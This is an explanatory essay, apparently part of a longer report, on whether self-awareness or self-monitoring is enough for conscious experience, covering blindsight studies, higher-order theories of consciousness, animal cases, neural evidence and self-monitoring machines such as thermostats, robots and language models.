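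The patch appeared at random in DB's blind or sighted field, with 50 trials for each. In the blind field he chose the right interval 84% of the time while reporting no awareness at all. In the sighted field he scored 56%, no better than guessing, and six people of about his age with normal vision averaged 57% on the same patch. In another test he reliably detected patches of 6% contrast in his blind field but needed 12% in his sighted field. So his success in the blind field was not just a faint remnant of normal sight.

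In an earlier run, with all the blind-field trials in a single block, DB scored 87% and said he was aware of the patch on 80% of trials. He described "feeling as if a finger is pointing through the screen", but denied that this was anything like seeing. In the later run, with the trials mixed, the patch was the same and his accuracy hardly changed, but he never reported being aware of the patch. Mixing the trials may have abolished the feeling, or it may have changed what DB was willing to call awareness. In the second case, his "unaware" answers are weaker evidence that he experienced nothing.

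### Blindsight or poor sight?

Some researchers think that blindsight patients do see, but so badly that they say they don't. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, studied GR, a 31-year-old woman who had lost the upper right quarter of her visual field after a brain haemorrhage. They showed her triangles, circles and squares, and asked her which figure had appeared and whether she had seen it. She said she had not seen 26 of the 33 figures shown in the damaged part of her field, but she named 12 of those 26 correctly.

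They then repeated the experiment with four answers about awareness: "not seen", "weak glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image". This time, GR's accuracy rose with the clarity she reported, in both the damaged and healthy parts of her visual field. When the researchers counted only "clear image" as seeing, the results looked almost the same as those from her earlier yes-or-no answers. They concluded that GR had been setting her threshold for "seen" too high, and that she had degraded conscious vision.

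That is a good reason to distrust yes-or-no questions about awareness, but GR was a doubtful case of blindsight. With three figures to choose from, random guessing would get at least 12 of 26 right about one time in eight. DB's 84% on a choice between two intervals is much harder to explain by luck, and the instructions he was given were meant to detect even the faintest awareness.

Evidence from other patients is mixed. Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, described a patient, GY, who could tell which way a spot was moving even at low speeds, when he reported no awareness of it. *The nature of blindsight* adds that GY fell to chance when researchers asked him to give the *opposite* of the correct answer. Someone who could dimly see a leftward arrow ought to be able to answer "right". This suggests that the information could prompt a response but wasn't available for GY to use as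 he chose. But *Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome* reports that another patient, ST, was better at telling the direction of movement when he was more aware of it. The paper attributes apparent cases of blindsight to the way researchers question patients. Weiskrantz reports that only a minority of people with this kind of damage show blindsight, so ST may lack an ability that DB has.

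If blindsight is poor conscious sight, higher-order theorists lose a favourite example, but this wouldn't refute their theory. *What Should Be the Roles of Conscious States and Brain States* offers a third interpretation, in which patients may have a lower-order awareness of the movement and lack only the higher-order awareness that would lead them to classify it as seeing. If that lower-order awareness is an experience, blindsight is a counterexample to higher-order theories.

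Even the standard interpretation doesn't favor higher-order theories over first-order ones. A woman known as D.F. has damage to both temporal lobes and can't tell by looking how a slot is tilted, but she can post a letter through it almost normally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a first-order explanation of such cases, in which a perception is conscious if it is available to belief and thought, and unconscious if it is available only to guide movement. D.F.'s perception of the slot guides her hand but doesn't inform her beliefs about its tilt. The same is roughly true of GY and the arrow. These patients lack both awareness of seeing and availability for thought, so their cases can't show which of the two makes a perception conscious.

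Dretske argued that experience doesn't need higher-order awareness. If you look carefully at two patterns of spots that are identical except for one extra spot, you may see every spot and still not notice that the patterns differ. Dretske concluded that you consciously saw the extra spot without being aware that you did. Higher-order theorists answer that you were aware of seeing that spot and missed only that it made the patterns different. This answer is convincing, because comparing two patterns takes more than being aware of seeing each of them.

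### What has to be added to seeing red

Suppose two drivers stop at the same red light, one attentively and the other on automatic pilot. Each driver's visual system produces a percept that represents red in much more detail than words can capture. There is something it is like for the attentive driver to see the light, and we can grant Armstrong's claim that there is nothing it is like for the other driver. Higher-order theorists disagree about what the attentive driver has that the other lacks.

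Armstrong, and later William Lycan, held that this awareness is an inner sense. A mechanism in the brain scans the output of the visual system, just as the eyes pick up light from the traffic signal. When it scans the percept of red, it produces a second, equally fine-grained percept with a content like *seems red* or *experience of red*. It does not scan the inattentive driver's percept. Since the scan need not involve any thought about oneself, inner sense is closer to what this report calls self-monitoring than to full self-awareness.

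Inner sense would explain how people can recognize a kind of experience without knowing anything about its causes. They would perceive their experiences, and so could learn to pick them out as they learn to pick out colours. But Peter Carruthers objected that an inner scanner that copied every detail of a visual experience would have to be nearly as complex as the visual system itself, and it is hard to see why one would have evolved. A scanner could also malfunction, in which case a driver might sincerely judge that a traffic light is red but that it seems orange, which apparently never happens.

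David Rosenthal replaces the second percept with a thought. The percept of red causes the attentive driver to think, in effect, "I am seeing red". The driver doesn't say this silently, notice thinking it or consciously infer it. But the thought must actually occur, and it is about the driver as well as the colour. In Rosenthal's theory, experience therefore depends on self-awareness in the full sense, because the driver represents a state as his or her own.

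Evolution can more easily explain thoughts about perceptions than inner scanners, because a creature that can think about its own perceptions can learn when not to trust them. But the theory seems to require a great many thoughts. From a high window you can see trees, roads, cars and people all at once, and each visible detail would seem to need its own thought or a place in one very complicated thought. Rosenthal's defenders can reply that people experience less than they suppose. Perhaps only the details you check become conscious, and because each one is conscious whenever you check it, the whole scene seems to have been conscious all along. Experiments in which people miss large changes to a picture give this reply some support. The reply is less persuasive for a painting, because even the small patch you are looking at may contain more shades than you have concepts for.

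Carruthers once proposed a theory that avoids this multiplication of thoughts, in which the attentive driver's percept enters a short-term memory store from which it *could* cause the thought "I am seeing red", though the thought need not occur. Carruthers also held that what a state represents depends partly on how other systems in the mind can use it. The driver has a system for thinking about minds that can treat the percept as a case of seeing, so the percept comes to represent both *red* and *seems red*.

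Carruthers illustrated this with a device that turns a video camera's output into patterns of touch on a blind person's back. At first the wearer feels only tickling, but after controlling the camera for a while, they begin to perceive objects at a distance, such as a ball coming closer. The touches are the same, but the systems that plan and control action have learned to use them differently. Carruthers thought that a system for thinking about minds could transform a percept of red in a similar way. The analogy shows that the use of a signal can affect what it represents. But since the wearer could already feel the touches, it doesn't show that use by a system for thinking about minds turns an unfelt percept into a felt one.

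Rosenthal objected that a disposition to think about something doesn't make anyone aware of it. One possible answer is that people know many things they have never considered, for example that wild zebras don't wear overcoats. But there is usually nothing it is like to know this until someone mentions it, so the example seems to help Rosenthal more than Carruthers. By 2017 Carruthers had abandoned higher-order theories in favour of a first-order one.

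Uriah Kriegel holds that the attentive driver has a single complex state that represents both the red light and itself. The driver attends mostly to the light but also has a faint, peripheral awareness of seeing it, and Kriegel thinks every experience includes something like this. Rocco Gennaro, who defends a related theory, doubts that such awareness is always present. When you are absorbed in a film or in putting together a bookcase, you may find no trace of it. Both philosophers are relying on their own introspection here, which the other can't check.

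### Why the higher-order thought need not be conscious

Rosenthal holds that the driver's perception of the red light is conscious only because the driver has a thought about it, such as "I am seeing red". That thought is usually unconscious, so it doesn't need a further thought to make it conscious, and Rosenthal avoids an infinite regress. If the driver pauses to reflect on what seeing red is like, another unconscious thought makes the first one conscious. This is introspection, which ordinary experience doesn't require.

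Rosenthal also argues for these unconscious thoughts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. An unconscious perception involves no thought about the perception, while introspection involves a conscious one. Ordinary conscious seeing lies between the two, so it seems to involve an unconscious thought about the perception. This argument assumes that the three cases differ only in whether there is a thought about the perception and whether that thought is conscious. A first-order theorist would say that ordinary seeing differs from unconscious perception in some other way, and that higher-order thoughts occur only in introspection.

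The reply to the regress succeeds because the thought that makes a state conscious can itself be unconscious. If it had to be conscious, a higher-order theory would be explaining experience by experience. The theory is instead the substantial and surprising claim that a kind of self-awareness that is not itself felt produces feeling when it has the right target.

Lycan gave up inner sense for a different reason. In 2001 he had offered a short argument for higher-order theories. He began from the premise that a conscious state is one whose subject is aware *of* being in it. Being aware of something means having it as the object of one's awareness, and a state can have an object only by representing it. He concluded that a conscious state must be one that another of the subject's mental states represents.

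In 2014 Lycan and Wesley Sauret rejected the middle step. Lycan had always meant the inner scanners in his theory to be a kind of attention, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Sauret found that the leading scientific theories of attention don't describe it as representing anything. On one such theory, Jesse Prinz's, attention is a process that connects first-order states with working memory. The attentive driver would then be aware of seeing red because attention has selected the percept, with no need for a second representation.

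Gennaro objects that this leaves the word "aware" unexplained. Sauret and Lycan suggest that the subject is acquainted with the state, but they don't offer a theory of acquaintance, and many philosophers who use the notion think it can't be analysed further. The objection is fair, but it doesn't restore Lycan's original argument, which required awareness to be representation. If attention can make a subject aware of a state without representing anything, the transitivity principle no longer leads to a higher-order theory, but to the question of what attention contributes to experience.

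### Thinking that you see red when you don't

A higher-order thought can misrepresent the mental state it is about. Suppose a driver's visual system represents the light as red, but the driver's higher-order thought is "I am seeing green". If the driver experiences red, the thought seems to make no difference to what the experience is like, and if the driver experiences green, the visual representation seems to make no difference. Now suppose the driver has the thought "I am seeing red" with no visual representation at all. Philosophers call this an empty higher-order thought. It is a particularly good test of whether self-awareness is enough for experience, because nothing else is present.

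Rosenthal accepts that the driver would experience red in such a case. He compares it with dental patients who feel pain during drilling although the relevant nerves are dead. In his view, fear and the drill's noise and vibration lead them to think they are in pain. He holds that this is enough for it to hurt, because consciousness is a matter of how your mind appears to you. When the dentist explains that the nerves are dead, the patients feel only the vibration.

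The case of the dental patients doesn't establish this. Fear might cause them to imagine pain vividly, or expecting pain might produce a real first-order pain, just as expecting relief can reduce one. In either case the patients would have a first-order state, so the thought would not be empty.

Block has a different objection. Pain is awful and matters in many ways to the person who has it, but he sees no reason why the mere thought that one is in pain, especially an unconscious thought, should be awful in the same way. Rosenthal and Josh Weisberg reply that the *seeming* of pain is what matters, and that the higher-order thought supplies it. But whether the thought does supply it is the point in dispute, since a thought can represent someone as being in pain without its seeming to them, in the felt sense, that anything hurts.

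Other higher-order theorists try to avoid the problem. Gennaro says that experience results only if the higher-order thought at least partly matches an existing first-order state. Richard Brown instead identifies the experience with having a suitable higher-order representation, whether or not its target exists. Rosenthal rejects Brown's version because he thinks the first-order state is what is conscious and that there is rarely anything it is like to be in the higher-order one. This seems hard to reconcile with his view that experience can occur where no first-order state exists. Jacob Berger proposes to resolve the conflict by treating consciousness as a property of persons, to whom things appear a certain way, rather than of their states.

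If Rosenthal or Brown is right, self-awareness could be enough for experience, because a being could have experience just by representing itself as having it. On Gennaro's view, false self-awareness produces no experience, so a being must also have perceptions or sensations to be aware of. His view is easier to believe, but it makes self-awareness only part of what is sufficient for experience.

### Why doesn't a rock become conscious?

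Being aware of a rock doesn't make the rock conscious, and Alvin Goldman asked why being aware of a perception should make the perception conscious. Lycan answered that a rock isn't a mental state, and only mental states can be conscious in the relevant sense. Robert Van Gulick and Gennaro add that a perception can combine with a representation of it to form a complex mental state, but a rock can't.

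Lycan is right that being aware of things needn't affect them all in the same way, just as watering makes seeds grow but not pebbles. But we know roughly what happens inside a seed when it gets wet. A higher-order theorist should likewise be able to explain what about a percept of red allows a thought to turn it into an experience. Even before the thought occurred, the percept was in the brain, representing red and helping to control the driver's foot.

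Rosenthal's best argument starts from how learning changes experience. People who learn new concepts for what they taste in a wine-tasting course come to have different experiences of wine, and people who take a music course may begin to hear the oboes as distinct from the clarinets. He argues that if new higher-order concepts can change what an experience is like, then higher-order thoughts are plausibly responsible for there being anything it is like to have it. But *oaky* is a concept of the wine and *oboe* is a concept of a sound, so neither is a concept of an experience. The examples show that learning changes perception, as when a drawing that looked like a tangle of lines suddenly looks like a rabbit, but a first-order theorist can accept that too.

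Many higher-order theorists reply that critics expect too much. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them aim only to explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states, and they give a separate account of qualities such as redness, which they think an unconscious percept can also have. Others point out that a good explanation need not make the alternative unimaginable, so being able to imagine a being with all the right higher-order thoughts and no experience doesn't count against the theory. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the theory is impossible, but the theory still needs positive support. The cases of the driver and the blindsight patient can't provide it, because both awareness and experience seem to be missing in them.

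### Infants, scrub jays and missing selves

A newborn baby or a cat in pain probably doesn't think "I am in pain". If experience requires such thoughts, babies and cats seem to have no experiences. Carruthers used to accept this conclusion for most animals. He suggested that people believe otherwise because they imagine an animal's experiences by having similar ones themselves, and then assume that the animal's are conscious too. This explanation could be correct even if the animals are conscious, so it doesn't give us a reason to abandon the belief that they are.

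Most higher-order theorists prefer to say that animals and infants have simpler higher-order thoughts. Gennaro suggests that an animal may lack the concept of an *experience* of green but have a concept of *seeing* green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a dilemma for him. If the concept is only of something green lying in the direction of someone's eyes, it is not about a mental state, so the thought isn't higher-order. If it is about a mental state, it is again doubtful that many animals have it.

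Some evidence supports Gennaro. Scrub jays remember what kind of food they hid, where and how long ago, and they use this to collect crickets before the insects rot. Some jays that hide food in front of another bird later return alone and move it. Rhesus monkeys trying to take a grape unnoticed choose a container that won't make a noise. Gennaro takes such behaviour to show that these animals have some concept of themselves or of other minds. But a jay could remember that the crickets are three days old without remembering the experience of hiding them, and a monkey could learn that noise leads to trouble without thinking about hearing. Even if jays do have such concepts, that wouldn't show that newborn babies have them, because babies do nothing comparable.

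Van Gulick proposes that the required self-representation can be implicit in how a state affects other states and guides behaviour. This allows babies and cats to count as conscious, but it is hard to exclude any creature. An animal's drinking implicitly represents its thirst, so any creature that drinks would have the required higher-order representation. If self-awareness is that common, it no longer explains why some states are conscious and others are not.

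Some adults who have taken a large dose of psilocybin or LSD also say that their sense of being anyone disappeared while the experience continued, and some practised meditators report something similar. In a 2018 review of these reports, Raphaël Millière and colleagues argued that "self-loss" covers several different changes, such as no longer thinking about one's past and future or losing the sense of having a body. So a report of losing one's self doesn't by itself show that every kind of self-awareness has gone.

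Higher-order theorists can reply that these people lose conscious thought about themselves but still have the unconscious thought "I am seeing red". This is consistent, since the theory doesn't require people to notice such thoughts. But the same reply could be used to dismiss any report of what an experience was like, so it gives little reason to believe the theory.

Philosophers in the tradition of Edmund Husserl and Jean-Paul Sartre reply differently. They distinguish reflecting on oneself from *pre-reflective* self-awareness, which they think belongs to every experience. Sartre's example is a man counting his cigarettes. He is thinking about the cigarettes, not himself, but if someone asks what he is doing, he can say at once that he is counting, without working it out from his behaviour. Dan Zahavi, who has developed this idea, describes it as being aware of an experience as one's own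 without thinking about the experience or oneself. A baby could have this awareness without any concept of a self, and someone on psilocybin could keep it after losing everything they would normally call "me".

People who later report these episodes remember them as things that happened to *them*, but this may not support Zahavi, because I can remember a scene and judge that I must have been the one who saw it, even if it didn't seem to be anyone's at the time. Disorders of self-awareness raise a similar doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a patient who feels so detached from pain in part of the body that "it feels as if it were somebody else's pain". Rosenthal replies that in such cases the patient is still aware of the pain as his own and is confused only about whose body part it is in. That may be true of patients who disown a limb, but it doesn't fit a pain that itself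 feels like someone else's. A defender of pre-reflective self-awareness could say that the pain must still have been present to the patient in some way, or the patient could not have described it.

It is unclear whether pre-reflective self-awareness is something more than having an experience. If it is, some experiences might lack it, and the reports of self-loss are evidence that some do. If it is only the fact that every experience is an experience *for* someone, no report could show it to be missing. Self-awareness would then be enough for experience, because it would be an aspect of having one. But the theory couldn't tell us which beings have experiences, because we would need to know that already to know which were self-aware.

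If babies, cats and meditators have experience without self-awareness, that doesn't refute the claim that self-awareness is enough for experience, but it does weaken the case for it. If a baby's pain is conscious without a higher-order state, then something else is enough to make a pain conscious, and that may well be what makes an adult's pain conscious too, rather than the thought "I am in pain".

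### Looking for the higher-order state in the brain

Higher-order theories don't require higher-order states to be in any particular part of the brain, but many defenders of these theories place those states in the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead. If they are right, disrupting that area should weaken or remove a person's experience of what they see without making them worse at responding to it, because earlier visual areas would still guide their responses. The result would be something like blindsight in people with normal eyes and visual cortex.

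In 2006, Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham created two conditions in which people identified shapes equally well but differed in how often they said they had seen them. This difference was associated with activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. In 2010, Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues disrupted the prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses and reported that people became worse at judging how well they had seen something, though they identified it as accurately as before. Daniel Bor and colleagues tried to repeat this in 2017 and didn't find the effect. Even a reliable result of this kind would show more about self-assessment than about experience, because a person may misjudge the clarity of an experience that hasn't changed.

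Evidence from brain damage poses a problem for the prefrontal version of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people continue to have experiences after extensive prefrontal damage, including lobotomies, while damage to particular visual areas can eliminate the experience of motion or cause blindness. Gennaro avoids this problem by locating the higher-order thoughts mostly further back in the brain. His proposal is consistent with the theory, but we can learn less from any one lesion if the higher-order state might be in many places.

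Recent work has narrowed the question but has not tested higher-order theories directly. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2025) reviews recordings from electrodes inside the human brain, which are far more precise than scans. In several of the studies, activity at the side of the prefrontal cortex changed with what people reported perceiving, as expected under higher-order theories. But none of the studies that compared conscious with unconscious perception looked specifically for a higher-order mechanism. When Stockart and colleagues (2025) used a task that required no report, they did not find a neural code for conscious perception in either the prefrontal or the posterior parietal cortex.

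The electrodes cover only a small part of the brain, so failing to find a code does not show that none exists. The null result also counts more against the prefrontal version of Rosenthal's theory than against theories on which the higher-order state only points to the percept in the visual cortex and marks it as something the person is experiencing. Rosenthal's thought "I am seeing red" specifies what the person sees, so there should be something about red for the electrodes to detect. If the higher-order state is only a pointer, the prefrontal cortex may contain no trace of red.

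An experiment that changed prefrontal activity would be more informative than one that only recorded it. *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (2025) considers doing this with focused sound waves, which can alter activity in a chosen part of the brain without surgery. But global workspace theory also predicts prefrontal activity, because it holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available for reasoning, memory and speech. If disrupting the prefrontal cortex did dim people's experience, the result would fit both higher-order theories and global workspace theory. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, find that rival theories often make predictions about the same measurements, so a result may challenge one of them without deciding between them. *Adversarial testing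 of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* describes a large test of those two theories against each other, which didn't include higher-order theories.

Researchers can remove a higher-order mechanism much more cleanly from an artificial system than from a brain. The experiment in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) uses software agents with a shared workspace, which holds the information for their task, and a self-model, which represents the state of that workspace. The paper predicts that an agent without its self-model will do its task as well as before but will no longer be able to judge when it is likely to be right. The unchanged task performance is almost guaranteed, because the agents can read the workspace directly. The predicted loss of judgment does test whether an agent needs a self-model to assess its own accuracy. But confirming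 it wouldn't show whether removing the self-model removed any experience, since nobody knows whether the agents had any to begin with.

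## Would a machine that monitors itself have experiences?

Suppose an engineer adds a spare temperature sensor to the thermostat and a circuit that compares the two sensors' readings. If they differ by more than 2 °C, the circuit lights a fault lamp and lets the spare sensor control the heater. The room is at 19 °C, and someone holds a candle under the main sensor until it reads 26 °C. The old thermostat would have left the heater off while the room got colder. The new one detects the 7 °C difference, lights the lamp, switches to the spare sensor and turns the heater on.

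This thermostat detects and uses information about its own states, so it monitors itself. If any state that carries information about another state of the same system counted as a higher-order state, the thermostat would have one. Yet hardly anyone would think that adding a spare sensor and a comparison had made it feel warm or cold.

Its self-monitoring is also shallow, because the circuit detects disagreement between the sensors rather than error. If the candle is under the spare, the readings differ by the same 7 °C, and the device switches to the wrong sensor. If both sensors drift together, their readings still agree and the lamp stays dark. A third sensor and a majority vote would solve the candle problem but not the drift. An engineer could keep making such improvements, but none of them looks like the point at which experience would begin.

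### Computers that check themselves

A laptop monitors itself. It measures its processor's temperature and slows down when the processor gets too hot, tests its own memory, and keeps a list of running programs. Georges Rey (1983), in *A Reason for Doubting the Existence of Consciousness*, built an argument on machines like this. He argued that an ordinary computer could have simple versions of the abilities people usually take as signs of consciousness, such as reasoning, planning and representing one's own states. Few people would call that computer conscious, so consciousness must be something more than these abilities. But Rey found nothing in human behaviour that needed this extra thing to explain it, and he concluded that we have a reason to doubt that anyone is conscious.

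Most readers don't accept Rey's conclusion. David Woodruff Smith (1988), in *Rey cogitans*, points out that the conclusion would be convenient for functionalists. If something without consciousness could play the same causal role as a conscious state, functionalism can't account for consciousness, but this is not a problem if consciousness doesn't exist. One can reject Rey's conclusion and still use his example. If computers monitor themselves and have no experiences, self-monitoring is not enough for experience.

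Lycan, who long defended inner sense, defined consciousness as "the functioning of internal attention mechanisms directed upon lower-order psychological states and events", as quoted on a University of Hong Kong course page. On this view, a laptop that tracks its processor's temperature doesn't qualify, because temperature isn't a psychological state and the laptop has no such states to monitor. He answered the objection about rocks in the same way.

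The reply works against laptops but may not work against more capable machines. The National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) considers any information-processing device people could make from ordinary materials, whatever its design, and assumes engineers have solved the problems of storing and retrieving information. If functionalism is right, a good enough robot of this kind would have perceptions and desires. If it also had internal attention mechanisms directed at those states, it would be conscious by Lycan's definition.

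Conscious Entities' *degrees of consciousness* (2019) summarizes a blog post in which Lycan separates "state consciousness", which is awareness of one's own mental state, from phenomenal consciousness. If internal monitoring explains only state consciousness, Lycan could be right about the robot even if it had no experiences. But then his definition wouldn't support the claim that self-awareness is enough for experience.

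### A network of five units

In 2007 Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner gave this kind of objection a general form, which they called the small network argument. Theories of consciousness usually propose a mechanism, such as feedback between brain areas or one state representing another. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner argued that a network of fewer than ten neurons could have most of the proposed mechanisms. Defenders of a theory must then either accept that such a network is conscious or admit that the theory is incomplete.

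A network of five units can have simple versions of the mechanisms that higher-order theories, feedback theories and global workspace theory associate with consciousness. If unit 1 becomes active when a red light is on, and unit 2 becomes active whenever unit 1 is, then unit 2 carries information about another state of the same network, as in higher-order theories. A connection from unit 2 back to unit 1 adds feedback. If unit 2 also sends its signal to units 3, 4 and 5, which control different responses, the information becomes widely available in the network, as in global workspace theory.

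A theorist can accept the consequence, as Giulio Tononi accepted that a big enough grid of logic gates would be conscious. They can also set a minimum size, but they would need an independent reason for it. David Rosenthal has a better reply, since he requires the thought "I am seeing red", and five units have no concept of seeing or of themselves. A theorist who says that the higher-order state only points to the percept can't give this reply, because unit 2 can do that. A theory that requires more sophisticated self-awareness can more easily exclude small networks, but it makes it harder to explain how babies and cats have experiences.

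Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger and Herzog later included the *unfolding argument* among four criteria that they applied to thirteen theories of consciousness. A theory should explain clear cases, such as the difference between being awake and being in dreamless sleep. It should deal with very small and very large networks, and it should say which systems other than human brains are conscious. It should also answer the unfolding argument, which starts from the fact that for any network with feedback, another without feedback gives the same outputs to the same inputs over a limited time. If a theory says that only the network with feedback is conscious, no report or other behaviour could show that the theory is right.

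These criteria make it harder for a theory to avoid awkward cases, but they don't settle the correct answer in each case. The small network argument in particular depends on the judgement that five units have no experience, which nobody knows how to check.

### Machines with a model of themselves

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that monitoring produces experience when it is part of a rich enough model of oneself. In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, a chapter of his 2001 book *Mind and Mechanism*, Drew McDermott starts with ordinary self-models. A program that keeps an inventory of office furniture may list the computer it runs on and predict that someone will replace that computer in six months. McDermott doesn't think this makes the program conscious. He asks what an intelligent robot's self-model would have to contain.

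A robot is standing next to a bomb with a lit fuse. Its model of the world includes a symbol, R, for the robot itself, and predicts that the explosion will destroy R unless R moves. This prediction makes the robot leave. But the model can't represent every cause of the robot's leaving, because making the prediction is one of those causes, and to represent it the model would have to contain a complete model of itself. The robot must therefore treat its next action as still open, and so it will believe that its choices are not determined by causes. In McDermott's view, this is all that free will amounts to.

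He explains the qualities of experience in a similar way. Suppose a robot sorts colours just as people do, but its speech system receives only information about how similar the colours of things are. If you ask how it knows that a house is green, it can answer only that the house looks like other green things. It has no access to the filters and calculations behind that judgement, so green will seem to it a simple quality that it can recognize but can't describe. If it can also examine output from its vision system that it has rejected, it can report that a stick in water *looks* bent although it is straight.

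McDermott calls the result "virtual consciousness" and argues that human consciousness is the same thing. He admits that the evidence doesn't exist yet. Cognitive scientists would have to find self-models of this kind in human brains and use them to explain everything people say about their sensations. If they did, he thinks, it would be very hard to keep believing in some further process of consciousness.

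So far this explains why a robot would *believe* that it had experiences. McDermott says nothing in the robot needs to have the quality of greenness, just as a book about Godzilla doesn't have to be taller than a building. But the book doesn't make Godzilla exist, so the analogy doesn't show that a robot that represents itself as having experiences actually has them. If you insist that you do more than believe you see green, McDermott can reply that the robot would insist on this too, and for the same reason. That weakens your insistence as evidence, but it doesn't show that you and the robot are alike in every other way. David Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), classes internal monitoring among the "easy problems", which are fully solved by explaining how a system performs a function. He thinks such an explanation would not be enough for experience. The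 disagreement is therefore about functionalism, and a better account of self-models would not resolve it.

Donald Perlis (1997), in *Consciousness as Self-Function*, comes closer to saying that self-awareness by itself is enough for consciousness. He asks you to imagine seeing an apple and then to remove the features of that experience one at a time, first the redness, then the brightness and shape, and finally the knowledge that an apple is there. Perlis suggests that you would be left with a bare sense of being there, which he calls the "ur-quale", and that this is a process of self-reference that a computer could carry out.

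Perlis proposes three rough conditions for this kind of self-reference: the system models something it is doing, the modelling is part of what it is doing, and the model represents that fact. Most self-reference does not meet them. Perlis imagines a robot called Ralph whose database contains the sentence "Ralph is American". Nothing in the sentence connects the name to the robot that stores it, and adding "I am Ralph" only gives the robot another sentence to interpret. But if Ralph has to order a new arm within 24 hours, it must keep its planning from using up the time. Keeping track of the planning also takes time, and so does keeping track of that. Ralph can avoid this regress only if it treats all of this activity, including its present act of keeping track, as one process and identifies that process as itself.

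A fairly simple program seems to come close to being such a machine, though Perlis believed in 1997 that nobody had tried to build one. The program has 60 seconds to finish a task and checks the clock as it works. Each check takes a tenth of a second, and during the check the program subtracts that tenth from the time remaining and records that it has done so. The check models its own duration, the modelling is part of the check, and the record represents this. Either some scheduling software has the ur-quale, or the three conditions leave out something it requires. Perlis might say that the program has no concept of itself as a single continuing thing, but he would then need to explain what such a concept is without assuming that its owner is already conscious.

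In 2017 Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider made a more cautious proposal in *Science*. They argued that people use the word "consciousness" for two kinds of processing: making information available throughout a system, and monitoring oneself. In one of their examples, an ordinary car's low-fuel signal does little except turn on a light. If the signal were available to the whole car, the navigation system could use it to find a petrol station. If the car also monitored itself, it would represent how reliable its fuel gauge was. A machine with both abilities, they wrote, would behave as though it were conscious. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel describes Lau as perhaps the leading scientific defender of higher-order theory, which may explain why self-monitoring is so prominent in the proposal.

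Olivia Carter and others, including Ned Block and Christof Koch, replied in *Science* the next year that this definition left out experience, which was what people wanted to know about. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider had already pointed to blindsight patients, who seem to lose experience along with both abilities. These cases are good evidence that the abilities go with experience in people. But the patients' injury destroys much of the primary visual cortex, so it can't show that experience requires only the two abilities. Sensory theorists would say that the damage removed the experience and that the loss of both abilities followed.

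### Knowing that your leg is hurt

Lenhart Schubert, in *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem* (2025), argues that a machine could know a great deal about itself and feel nothing. In July 2025 he asked Gemini, Google's language model, what sort of being it was, when it was created and whether it could see or hear. It answered accurately. Schubert says Gemini has *objective self-awareness*, meaning that it can describe itself correctly as an object, much as one of its developers could. He doesn't think it has any experiences.

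He supports this with imaginary people whom he calls sensory mimics. Bob is deaf and wears glasses that turn speech and other sounds into text. When Bob remarks on a noisy motorbike or a favourite song on the radio, he isn't lying, but he hears nothing. Moving the electronics inside his skull wouldn't make him hear. Charlene was born unable to feel pain, which is a real condition. She wears a suit that detects injuries and tells her through earbuds where she is hurt and how badly. When she shouts "Ow, my leg!" she is letting other people know that she needs help.

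Charlene is the better example for the question of self-awareness, because what she learns is about herself. She represents the injury as her own, reasons about it and acts on it, but it doesn't hurt. So a person can be aware that her body is damaged without feeling the damage. A higher-order theorist can accept this, because Charlene thinks that she is *injured*, not that she is *in pain*, and she inferred it from what she hears. Rosenthal would say that if she came to think "I am in pain" without any conscious inference, she would feel pain. Schubert's example refutes only looser theories, which hold that representing any condition of oneself is enough to feel it.

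The mimics also all have some experiences. Bob sees the words on his glasses, and Charlene hears the voice in her earbuds. Schubert thinks one could build a robot that received all its knowledge as sentences and had no experiences, but that claim goes well beyond cases in which people have lost one kind of experience and kept the rest.

Schubert himself thinks experience needs facts to be joined to a detailed sensory field. When you look at a mug, you see a surface with some colour and brightness at every point. Each point also belongs to the mug, or to its handle, and you can always look more closely. Bob's glasses give him only the facts. Schubert's view fits what people say about seeing, and it implies that more self-knowledge would not give Gemini experiences. But Schubert grants that a robot with such a field might still feel nothing, so the proposal identifies at most a necessary condition.

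Gemini's answers are also weak evidence of self-monitoring. A model could learn from documents to describe itself as a language model without detecting anything about its present state. To test for self-monitoring, researchers have to change something about the system and check whether the system detects the change.

### Apes, fish and robots in front of mirrors

In the mirror test, which Block used to illustrate self-consciousness, researchers mark an animal's body. Gordon Gallup, who introduced the test in 1970, used a dye that his chimpanzees couldn't feel or smell. Those that had lived with a mirror for ten days touched the marks, but those that had never had one did not.

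A small reef fish called the cleaner wrasse, which eats parasites off other fish, also seems to pass the mirror test. In experiments that Masanori Kohda and colleagues published in 2022, researchers put a brown mark on the throats of 14 newly tested fish. All 14 scraped their throats against something, but only when they had a mirror. Seeing another fish with the same mark didn't make them scrape. Blue and green marks had no effect either, probably because they don't look like parasites. So an animal that recognizes itself can still fail the test because it doesn't care about the mark.

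Robots can pass simpler versions of self-recognition tests. Kevin Gold and Brian Scassellati programmed a robot called Nico to learn how soon its arm moved after it sent a command to its motors. Nico then classified its reflection as itself because the reflection moved within the expected time. In 2015, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues told three small robots that two of them had received a "pill" that stopped them from speaking, and asked which pill each had been given. One stood up and said that it didn't know. When it heard its own voice, it corrected itself, because it could now prove that it had not received the silencing pill.

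To pass any of these tests, an animal or machine has to connect something it perceives with its own body or actions. In the chimpanzee, this ability may come with a concept of itself, but the robots show that a program can make this connection by matching commands with their results, or by applying rules its programmers supplied. A mirror also shows a body, whereas higher-order theories are about awareness of one's own mental states. The fish may know that there is a parasite on *its* throat without having any idea that it is seeing one. People who think that fish feel pain have better reasons, such as how fish behave when they are injured, and the mirror test adds little to them.

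### Agents that notice when their messages go wrong

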